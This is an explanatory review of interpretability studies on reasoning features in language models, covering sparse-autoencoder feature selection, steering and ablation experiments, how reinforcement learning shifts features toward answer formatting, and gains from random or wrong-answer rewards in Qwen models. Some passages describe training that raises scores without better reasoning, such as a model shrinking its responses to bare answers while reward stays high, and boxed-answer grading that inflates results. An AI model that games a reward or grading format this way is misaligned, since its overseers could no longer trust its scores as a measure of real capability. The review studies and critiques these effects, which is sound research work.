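The two fractions are the feature's share of all activation near the words and its share elsewhere. H is an entropy between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature has 0.5 per cent of the activation near the words and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, H is 1 and the score is 0.004. If it responds equally to only two, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.0012. A feature that responds only to "wait" has an H of 0 and a negative score. But a feature that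 detects all ten words would score very well, whether or not the model was reasoning.

Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest scores, read passages where each was active, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 in turn while the model solved MATH-500 problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or cost up to 2 points, and eight cost up to 4 points. The nine best went on to a larger test, along with feature 3942, which shortened answers. Without amplification, accuracy (by majority vote over four answers) was 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024, 93.2 on MATH-500 and 50.0 on GPQA Diamond, with average traces of about 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens. For the features with published results, the table shows the change in accuracy in points, with the change in trace length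 in tokens in brackets:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1,300) | −0.2 (−500) | −3.5 (−1,200) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2,300) | +2.2 (+200) | +2.0 (+600) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1,600) | +1.8 (+200) | +4.0 (+400) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1,700) | +0.8 (+800) | +1.0 (+1,100) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+400) | +1.0 (+300) | +3.0 (+200) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+1,600) | +1.0 (+300) | +4.0 (+100) |
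| 61104 | +13.4 (−400) | +1.8 (−300) | +3.0 (−400) |

The abstract reports a 2.2 per cent gain in accuracy and traces 20.5 per cent longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while feature 16778 produced the longest traces and raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had by far the largest effect on AIME but made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so extra length can't explain its gain.

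The gains are uncertain. The largest is four more AIME problems solved out of 30, from the best of ten features. The team chose nine of the ten for their scores on MATH-500, which biases the later MATH-500 results upwards. The comparison includes no random features, so it doesn't show that amplifying a reasoning feature helps more than amplifying any other.

Galichin and colleagues also argue that the features appear only in reasoning models. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuned it on activations from other combinations of model and text. A feature counted as present if a direction in the fine-tuned SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. When the base model processed reasoning traces, 4 per cent of the 46 features were present. When the reasoning model processed them, 51 or 60 per cent were present, depending on the order of fine-tuning.

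Another result from the same experiment weakens this evidence for new mechanisms. When the reasoning model processed ordinary text, the SAE contained none of the 46 features, even though they came from that model. A feature's absence from an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. The threshold is also strict. The backtracking directions that Ward and colleagues found in these two models had a similarity of 0.74. If they had been slightly less similar, the base model's direction would have counted as missing.

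### A few inserted words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, directly tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to its vocabulary. They used six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the SAE from Galichin's team, but selected their own features rather than testing the 46.

Their selection method, common in this field, contrasts reasoning text with ordinary text. The reasoning text came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with traces, and from General Inquiry, a set of questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection drawn mostly from the web. The team cut everything into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages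 divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

A feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2, has a Cohen's d of 1. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. But the two kinds of text also differ in subject, tone and vocabulary, and a feature for any of these would also rank high. A feature for reasoning in general should be in the top 100 with either reasoning dataset, but in the Gemma 3 models the two datasets' lists shared only 11 to 32 features.

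To test whether each candidate feature responds to reasoning or only to certain words, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. For example, the sentence "Light rain will reach the coast by noon" in a weather report could become "Wait therefore light rain will reach the coast by noon." The new sentence contains no backtracking or inference, so if a supposed backtracking feature activates on it, the feature is responding to the word "wait".

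The team tried eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding short phrases. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the method that affected it most. The table shows the percentage of candidate features whose activation rose by at least a small amount (d of 0.2) and, in brackets, the percentage whose activation rose by a large amount (d of 0.8). The ranges cover three layers.

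| Model | s1K candidates | General Inquiry candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 45–79 (23–54) | 56–83 (29–47) |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 89–90 (58–66) | 72–79 (39–47) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77 (46) | 59 (25) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 (37) | 67 (26) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46 (8) | 43 (6) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56 (2) | 43 (1) |

Only R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model, so the evidence about reasoning models comes from one layer of one network. The larger percentages also count a feature as failing if any of the eight methods had even a small effect on it. Such a feature could react slightly to "wait" and much more strongly to actual reconsideration. The numbers in brackets are more convincing, but they vary greatly between models.

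The paper also reports that, in one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, inserting a few words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. The inserted words therefore reproduced the strongest activations much better than the typical ones.

### Imitations and paraphrases

Some candidate features barely reacted to inserted words. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per model, layer and dataset, using Gemini 3 Pro to write counterexamples. Gemini received passages that activated a feature, proposed a description of what the feature detected, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and it counted if activation passed half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning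 that was meant not to activate it, and it counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three successful counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, nor did any of the 117 from Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models. For instance, feature 163 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was active on text where a model planned an explanation, but also on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass. It seems to detect sentences of the form "To do this, first you need to do that".

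Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. In one supposedly reasoning-free text, a person works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is simple reasoning. One paraphrase of a plan for discussing the ethics of AI leaves out the planning and just states where the ethical risks are greatest. A feature that tracked reasoning perfectly could have been wrongly counted as failing on both.

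The standard is also strict, because three examples of each kind are enough to reject a feature that is right nearly all the time. The study has no positive control, such as a feature that other evidence already ties to an abstract property, so it is hard to know whether any SAE feature could pass.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour words. Suppose reasoning text adds a cue of strength 1 along a single direction, for a word such as "wait". It also adds a part that varies with how each step is expressed, which has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, typically at about 0.1 each. The sparsity penalty in effect shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets the smaller ones to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8, but only about 1 per cent of the spread-out part is left, measured by squared size. The argument explains how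 a word detector could come to stand for reasoning, but it doesn't show that this happened, and it assumes that reasoning has no compact direction of its own, which is the point in dispute.

The study also includes a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. The team amplified each of the top three features to the same relative strength that Galichin's team had used. Accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 26.7 per cent to 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 respectively, and on GPQA Diamond from 37.9 to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3. Two of the features lowered accuracy substantially, although the abstract describes the results as "minimal changes". A score of 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a readable answer, which makes the drop weak evidence about whether the feature is related to reasoning.

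### Removing the most active features

Amplifying a feature can't show that a model depends on it. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, instead suppressed features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They ran the model with its normal trace and with an empty trace, and trained a separate SAE at layer 13 for each mode. With the normal trace, the dominant feature, 4416, was active on intermediate calculations and phrases such as "let's see". With the empty trace, the dominant feature was active on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Because the SAEs were trained separately, some differences between the two sets of features may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

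The team then suppressed the three features with the highest total activation while the model wrote its trace:

| Feature suppressed | Change in "wait"-type phrases per 1,000 tokens | Change in LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | Outputs with a boxed answer | Change in output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | 0% | +107% |

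Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same representations. It is at least as likely that suppressing the features damaged the model's output in general, since the most active features in a layer may contribute to almost everything the model writes. The team didn't suppress other features of similar strength as a control. They also didn't report accuracy, and an automatic grader might have marked sound reasoning as wrong because the model boxed hardly any answers.

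Lexical diversity fell by 63 per cent after feature 28634 was suppressed, and the paper treats this as a sign of repetition. But this measure is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, so it tends to fall as text gets longer. The output was about 5.5 times as long, so it contained roughly twice as many distinct words as before.

### Criteria for a reasoning feature

A convincing reasoning feature should stay active when the reasoning is reworded and inactive on text that only imitates the style. Removing it should also lower accuracy on problems that require reasoning, by more than on other tasks and by more than removing equally active features chosen at random. The definition in Ma and colleagues covers rewording and imitation but not accuracy. All of these tests are needed, because a feature could track reasoning without the model using it, and removing a punctuation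 feature could also make a proof fail.

| Features | Active after rewording | Silent on imitation | Removal lowers accuracy specifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 features from Galichin and colleagues | not tested | not tested | not tested; amplifying some raised accuracy |
| Candidates from Ma and colleagues | none of those examined | none of those examined | not tested |
| Three most active features from Cheng and colleagues | not tested | not tested | formatting collapsed; accuracy not reported |
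| Surprise feature from Kim and colleagues | not tested | not tested | subtracting it cost 3.3 points on Countdown; no other task tested |
| 5,623 "Wait" features from Hu, Ward and colleagues | not tested | not tested | lower accuracy on AIME 2025 only |

No published feature in the table meets all the criteria. The "Wait" features come closest to meeting the removal criterion, but they are a large group, and removing them lowered the score on a 30-problem exam by only 6 points. These gaps also matter when researchers track features across RL checkpoints, because an increase in a feature's activity may only mean that the model uses certain words more often.

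These failures don't rule out internal representations of reasoning in models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information may be spread over many features, or that a single feature may respond to both a word and the reasoning that usually accompanies it.

### How a word can change the reasoning

Even a feature that only detects a word can affect accuracy, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose the model writes "wait" at 5 per cent of the points where it could, and checks its work 80 per cent of the time after "wait" but only 10 per cent of the time otherwise. It then checks at 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5 per cent, of these points. If amplifying the feature raises the chance of "wait" to 30 per cent, the model checks at 31 per cent of them, even though the feature contains no information about errors. The ability to check comes from the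 rest of the network, which has learned what usually follows "wait". Wang and colleagues found the same kind of effect with "Okay" and, after they changed the training data, with "chicken".

A feature might also act before the word appears. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) measures how much each of 32,768 features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B raises or lowers the model's score for "wait" as the next token. A feature found this way can't simply be detecting that "wait", because the model hasn't written it yet. It might respond to a possible mistake, or to something as simple as the end of a sentence.

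Models don't seem to need words like "wait" to check their work. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) prevented two distilled models from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about thirty other words. The models still verified results, using different wording. In the 7B model, accuracy rose from 63.7 to 66.0 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and from 21.6 to 23.4 on AIME 2024, but fell from 91.2 to 89.5 on GSM8K. In the 1.5B model, it fell from 15.1 to 10.1 per cent on AIME. Banning random words or equally common ones generally gave lower scores than banning these.

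The gains may come partly from a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Park and colleagues measured 40 per cent on AIME 2024 for the same 7B model, so the limit probably cut off many solutions. If the ban discouraged long detours, it would have helped the model finish within the limit. On GSM8K, where the problems are short and the limit should matter least, the ban lowered accuracy in both models.

Combining this ban with steering would show how a feature affects accuracy. If amplifying feature 61104 still raised accuracy when the model couldn't write any of the associated words, the feature would be doing more than prompting them. If the gain disappeared, the words themselves would probably be responsible.

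## Following a model's features through reinforcement learning

Even a feature that only detects certain words can help show what RL changes, as long as researchers can recognise it at every stage of training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked features this way in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained the model with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what RL adds after instruction tuning.

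### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint and comparing the features fails, partly because features are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes, so feature 4974 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 4974 in another.

Matching features by direction solves only part of the problem, because the features an SAE finds depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that had different starting points and counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The overlap was 42 per cent in the small model Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. A researcher who trained separate SAEs before and after RL could therefore conclude that RL had replaced most of a model's features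 when it had changed nothing.

The features that fail to reappear may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions. Most responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. The result is less reassuring for a study of RL, because much of what RL changes is formatting.

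*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses separate SAEs for different checkpoints and matches features by how similarly they respond to the same texts. Du and colleagues avoided matching by training a single Top-K SAE with 12,288 features on pooled activations from all 13 checkpoints, including the original model, and then freezing it. Each feature number therefore refers to the same direction throughout training. Pooling matters because an SAE trained only on the last checkpoint may fit earlier ones badly, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports for the initial training of Pythia-160M.

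Du and colleagues then measured each feature's drift:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

where ā_f(t) is the average strength of feature f over all prompts at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint. Suppose a feature is active at strength 2 on 10 of 100 prompts, so its average is 0.2. If it is active at the same strength on 30 prompts after RL, its average is 0.6 and its drift is +0.4. The drift would also be +0.4 if the feature stayed active on only 10 prompts but at strength 6, so the team also recorded how often each feature was active.

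They took these measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The SAE also left about 52 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. The measurements would therefore not detect drift that appeared only partway through a solution or only in the unexplained variation.

### Step breaks, operators and delimiters

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. Du and colleagues also list a drift of 0.47 for one feature in their main run, so the two analyses probably use different scales. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that grew weaker respond to connecting text and to things and units named in the problem.

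About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues call the change gradual, but they had a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so their measurements can't show how gradually it happened within those first 50.

The pattern of more formatting and less content also appeared with other RL algorithms and other SAE designs. The exact features are less certain, because the most strengthened directions in different sparse designs had a cosine similarity of about 0.30. That is above the roughly 0.05 expected by chance but below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match.

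### Strict and lenient accuracy

The reward encouraged formatting because it required a correct answer inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer in that format, and lenient accuracy, which accepts it in any form. In a problem about Billy's DVDs, the original model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the required formatting, so it was correct only by the lenient measure. The RL-trained model did essentially the same arithmetic but put the 7 in answer tags, so it was correct by both.

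Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with a wrapper. If a model solves 30 per cent of problems and wraps 10 per cent of its answers, its strict accuracy is about 3 per cent. If RL raises the share of wrapped answers to 60 per cent and the model still solves 30 per cent of problems, strict accuracy rises to about 18 per cent.

To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, the team added their directions to the original model at layer 27 (all figures are percentages):

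| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At strength 10, steering roughly matched RL on strict accuracy, and random directions didn't produce the same peak. The published figures fit a test of 120 problems, so steering beat RL by two problems. Lenient accuracy changed by at most seven problems at this strength, which could be due to chance. The features are therefore good evidence about why the model began to wrap its answers, but only weak evidence that they explain why it might reason better.

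Du and colleagues state in their abstract that steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. In the table, steering adds 14.2 points of strict accuracy and RL adds 12.5, so steering recovers about 114 per cent of RL's gain. The 80 per cent may come from a run trained on GSM8K, in which strict accuracy on that benchmark rose by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5, so about 78 per cent of the strict gain came from formatting. On MATH-500, the same run gained 13 and 3 points, which gives 77 per cent. If so, the figure is the share of RL's gain that came from formatting, rather than the share that steering recovered. The formatting share also varies widely across the team's other runs, from 43 per cent to more than 100.

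Grading can have a similar effect on published results. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares two ways of extracting answers from the same outputs on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. Measured accuracy rose by 30.6 points after RL when only boxed answers were read, but by 9.8 points when other forms were also accepted. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than those in Qwen's official figures or standardised evaluations.

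Prompting can also produce some of RL's gains. Under a different evaluation protocol, Du and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt of a model that had not been trained with RL. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent that the RL-trained model scored without examples. On MATH-500 it rose only from 36.0 to 45.2, compared with 61.4 for the RL-trained model without examples. The examples may have been a poor fit for MATH-500, since they lowered the RL-trained model's score to 45.0.

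### Gains beyond formatting

Training seemed to level off, which Du and colleagues traced to a learning rate that shrank on schedule. They restarted from that point with a constant rate and ran 2,000 more steps. Strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8 per cent, and 98.3 per cent of answers had a wrapper. The team says lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent after the restart, but their table lists 30.0 as the original model's score. The gain of 10.8 points, about 13 problems out of 120, therefore covers both stages of training. This gain is still the study's clearest sign that RL did more than change the format.

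The researchers also looked for features involved in arithmetic, keeping those that met four conditions, including being strong in the original model's rare correct solutions and growing stronger with RL. Removing this set from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 20.8 to 11.7 per cent on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Scores on logic puzzles and general knowledge hardly changed. This removal test is more convincing than those for the "Wait" and surprise features, but it concerns only arithmetic. The size of the effect is uncertain because the table that reports these results also lists drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K.

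Holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the original model raised its accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The original model does activate these features, but their activity fades as it writes, whereas the RL-trained model sustains it. This fits the timing account, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mechanism that keeps the features active after RL is new.

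### Twenty-nine problems that RL fixed

Du and colleagues then asked whether RL had made any problems newly solvable. They used a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but got right after RL. They sampled 64 answers to each from the base model:

| Tries per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
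| Problems solved at least once (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once in 64 tries, so for these problems RL made existing solutions more likely. However, the base model had only narrowly missed them, and its average chance of success per try was already 23.5 per cent. They also came from a benchmark of school word problems, and new abilities would more likely show up on harder ones. Even though the base model solved all 29, up to about 10 per cent of such problems could still be beyond its reach in 64 tries. The test therefore adds a little evidence that RL makes existing solutions more likely, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute over pass@k.

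### New features and their turnover

The team also planned a synthetic benchmark with known features to test whether RL can create new ones, but they report no results from it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for new features with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two or more models at once to produce one list of features for all of them. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with RL or by fine-tuning on traces from a larger model. After RL, nearly all features were still shared with the base model, whereas fine-tuning produced many more that were specific to the trained model.

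This agrees with the small drift that Du and colleagues measured, but the timing is different. The 50 features most specific to the RL-trained model changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. Part of this turnover may come from the method, because Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separate crosscoders are not directly comparable. The top features after fine-tuning stayed stable under the same method, so the comparison is still somewhat informative. But few features stand out after RL, so small errors could easily reshuffle the top 50.

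Shi and colleagues also amplified a small set of features in each base model, 50 in one and 16 in the other. On questions that only the RL-trained version had answered correctly, this raised accuracy by 12.5 to 56 points. Since the base models had failed all these questions, any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise accuracy. On a four-option question, a random answer would be right a quarter of the time. They report no control with random features.

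More new features don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems of different difficulty and compared the resulting models using one frozen SAE. Training on hard problems brought out 35 features that the other sets didn't, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet the model trained on hard problems scored 65.0 per cent on MATH-500, while one trained on all the problems scored 72.2. Some of the features that hard problems strengthened responded to the letters that label points in geometry, or to LaTeX subscripts.

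### Tic-tac-toe as a test case

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 legal positions and a program can compute the best moves in each. In mathematics, by contrast, nobody can list every concept that a good solver should represent. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO, rewarding legal moves, the right format and, in the harder task, the best move. The table gives best-move accuracy in per cent. For the last two columns, they replaced X and O with other symbols or drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words.

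| Model | Before RL | After RL | Other symbols | Drawn board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.4 | 42.1 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.0 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 22.6 |

The researchers forced the untrained models to use the required template, so answer format can't explain these gains. But much of the improvement may come from learning the game's notation, which numbers the squares 1 to 9 for X and 10 to 18 for O. Before RL, the 1.5B model made a legal move only 11.7 per cent of the time. In positions with five or more choices, the trained model found a best move 64 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a player picking legal moves at random, so it had learned more than the notation.

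Nagar and Tan trained their SAEs on general web text, so that the features wouldn't merely mirror the game data. They used the features to rebuild the activations at the end of the prompt, compressed the result to two dimensions with a method called t-SNE, and measured how well the main axis separated different kinds of position. Their measure, the F-statistic, is larger when groups are further apart relative to the spread within them. In layer 12 of the 1.5B model, it changed as follows:

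| Property of the position | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 |

They conclude that RL makes the model rely more on facts that the prompt states or directly implies, such as how far the game has gone, and doesn't build strategic concepts. But t-SNE can distort distances, and the main change disappears without it. Along the largest direction of variation in the raw activations, the stage of the game explained about 20 per cent of the variation both before and after RL, but the share explained by whose turn it was fell from 15.1 to 6.2 per cent.

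Their probes are better evidence because they use the raw activations, without an SAE or t-SNE. The probes for turn and stage scored 1.000 both before and after RL, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe for the strategic situation scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. RL therefore added no strategic information that these probes could detect at the end of the prompt.

### Whether the model follows the board or the prompt

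A model that understood the board should play the same way however the prompt presents it. Replacing the symbols lowered the 1.5B model's score by only 5.5 points, but drawing the board lowered it by 25. Nagar and Tan interpret this as reliance on the wording of the prompt. The model clearly relies on it to some extent, but it still found the best move half the time on a drawn board, compared with 12 per cent before RL, so a good part of its skill carried over.

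When a board was rotated or reflected, the model chose the corresponding move 57 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on symmetry groups missing from its training data was 71.9 per cent, close to the 72.9 per cent on training positions. The model had learned something that worked on unfamiliar boards, but it didn't treat a rotated board as the same position.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the model chooses its move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the location of one piece and had different best moves, then copied the activation at the answer position from one board to the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the source board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. Steering along the direction that represents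 whose turn it is never made the model play the other player's moves. The reorganisation in layer 12 may therefore have little to do with the model's better play.

Like Du and colleagues, Nagar and Tan measured features before the model began to write, so they could have missed strategy the model worked out in its trace. In one trace, the model planned ahead, writing that if Player 2 took a certain square, Player 1 would have to block. The model chose an optimal move, but it miscounted the pieces on the board in the same trace. The trace may be a poor record of how the model chose the move, or the model may plan with an unreliable representation of the board. Tracking the same features through the trace would help distinguish these possibilities.

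### From short runs to large reasoning models

The models in these two studies differ greatly from reasoning models such as R1 or QwQ. Most have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training problems need only short solutions. In one heavily trained run, Du and colleagues saw responses to training problems shrink from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give only the answer. Reasoning models usually learn to write longer traces, which reach thousands of tokens. The team found the same formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but removing the features from those models gave inconclusive results.

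Better formatting can also add less to the scores of stronger models. It can close only the gap between strict and lenient accuracy, which was 22.5 points in the original 1.5B model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B that Ward and colleagues started from already scored 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, so most of its answers must have been readable, and no change of any kind could add more than 16.6 points. If a reasoning model beats such a baseline by 30 or 40 points on AIME, formatting is unlikely to be the main reason.

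The length of training matters for the same reason. After the extra 2,000 steps, Du and colleagues' model wrapped nearly every answer, so any further gain in strict accuracy could only have come from more correct answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. If it also learned its format early, as the Open-Reasoner-Zero models did, better formatting could have raised its score only a little during most of its training.

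## Gains from random rewards and leaked test questions in Qwen models

RL can raise a model's test scores even when the reward is unrelated to whether the answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule for rewarding an answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

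| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| About half of all answers, picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

To choose the wrong answers, the team took questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer.

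On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards for correct answers did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Models from other families rarely benefited from rewards other than those for correct answers. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with those or majority-vote rewards.

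### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues think that RL brought out useful habits that the Qwen models had formed in pretraining. Their main example is what they call code reasoning, in which a model writes Python code and then makes up the output, since it can't run the code. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35 per cent for the rest, but only 28 fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, 95.6 per cent of answers contained code. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have added about 10 points, or about half of the gain.

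The team also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution. This raised its score to 64.4 per cent, much as "Okay" helped Olmo, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, answers with code were less accurate than answers without it, and the gains came almost entirely from switching to answers without code.

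Code can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", rewarding boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Wrong-answer rewards also carry some information, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and the model had to state a readable answer to be rewarded.

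### How a random reward could favour a habit

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Each answer's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping stops them from cancelling. With a clipping limit ε of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, positive advantages stop raising it, but negative ones still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent, negative advantages stop lowering it, but positive ones still raise it.

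A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both its upper limit of 0.6 and its lower limit of 0.4, so the two corrections roughly balance. For a token at 0.9, the limits are 1.08 and 0.72. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it can cross only the lower limit, and only the upward correction applies. Over many updates, likely tokens should become more likely, which should strengthen the model's existing habits.

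When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But the test is not decisive, because those runs were unstable and some improved while others got worse, depending on the random seed. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and add that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability.

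Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculating that the clipping bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but this doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the contrast between model families. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gains and attributed the reported ones to algorithmic heuristics and flaws in evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

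The starting score is also misleadingly low. Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 per cent without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template and 72.2 per cent without it. In the original experiment, random rewards brought the model to 70.8 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template, and correct rewards brought it to 78.5 per cent. Most of the gain from random rewards therefore seems to make up for an unsuitable prompt, though the two teams' settings may differ in other ways. *Spurious Rewards* is also one of the seven papers whose starting scores Chandak and colleagues checked.

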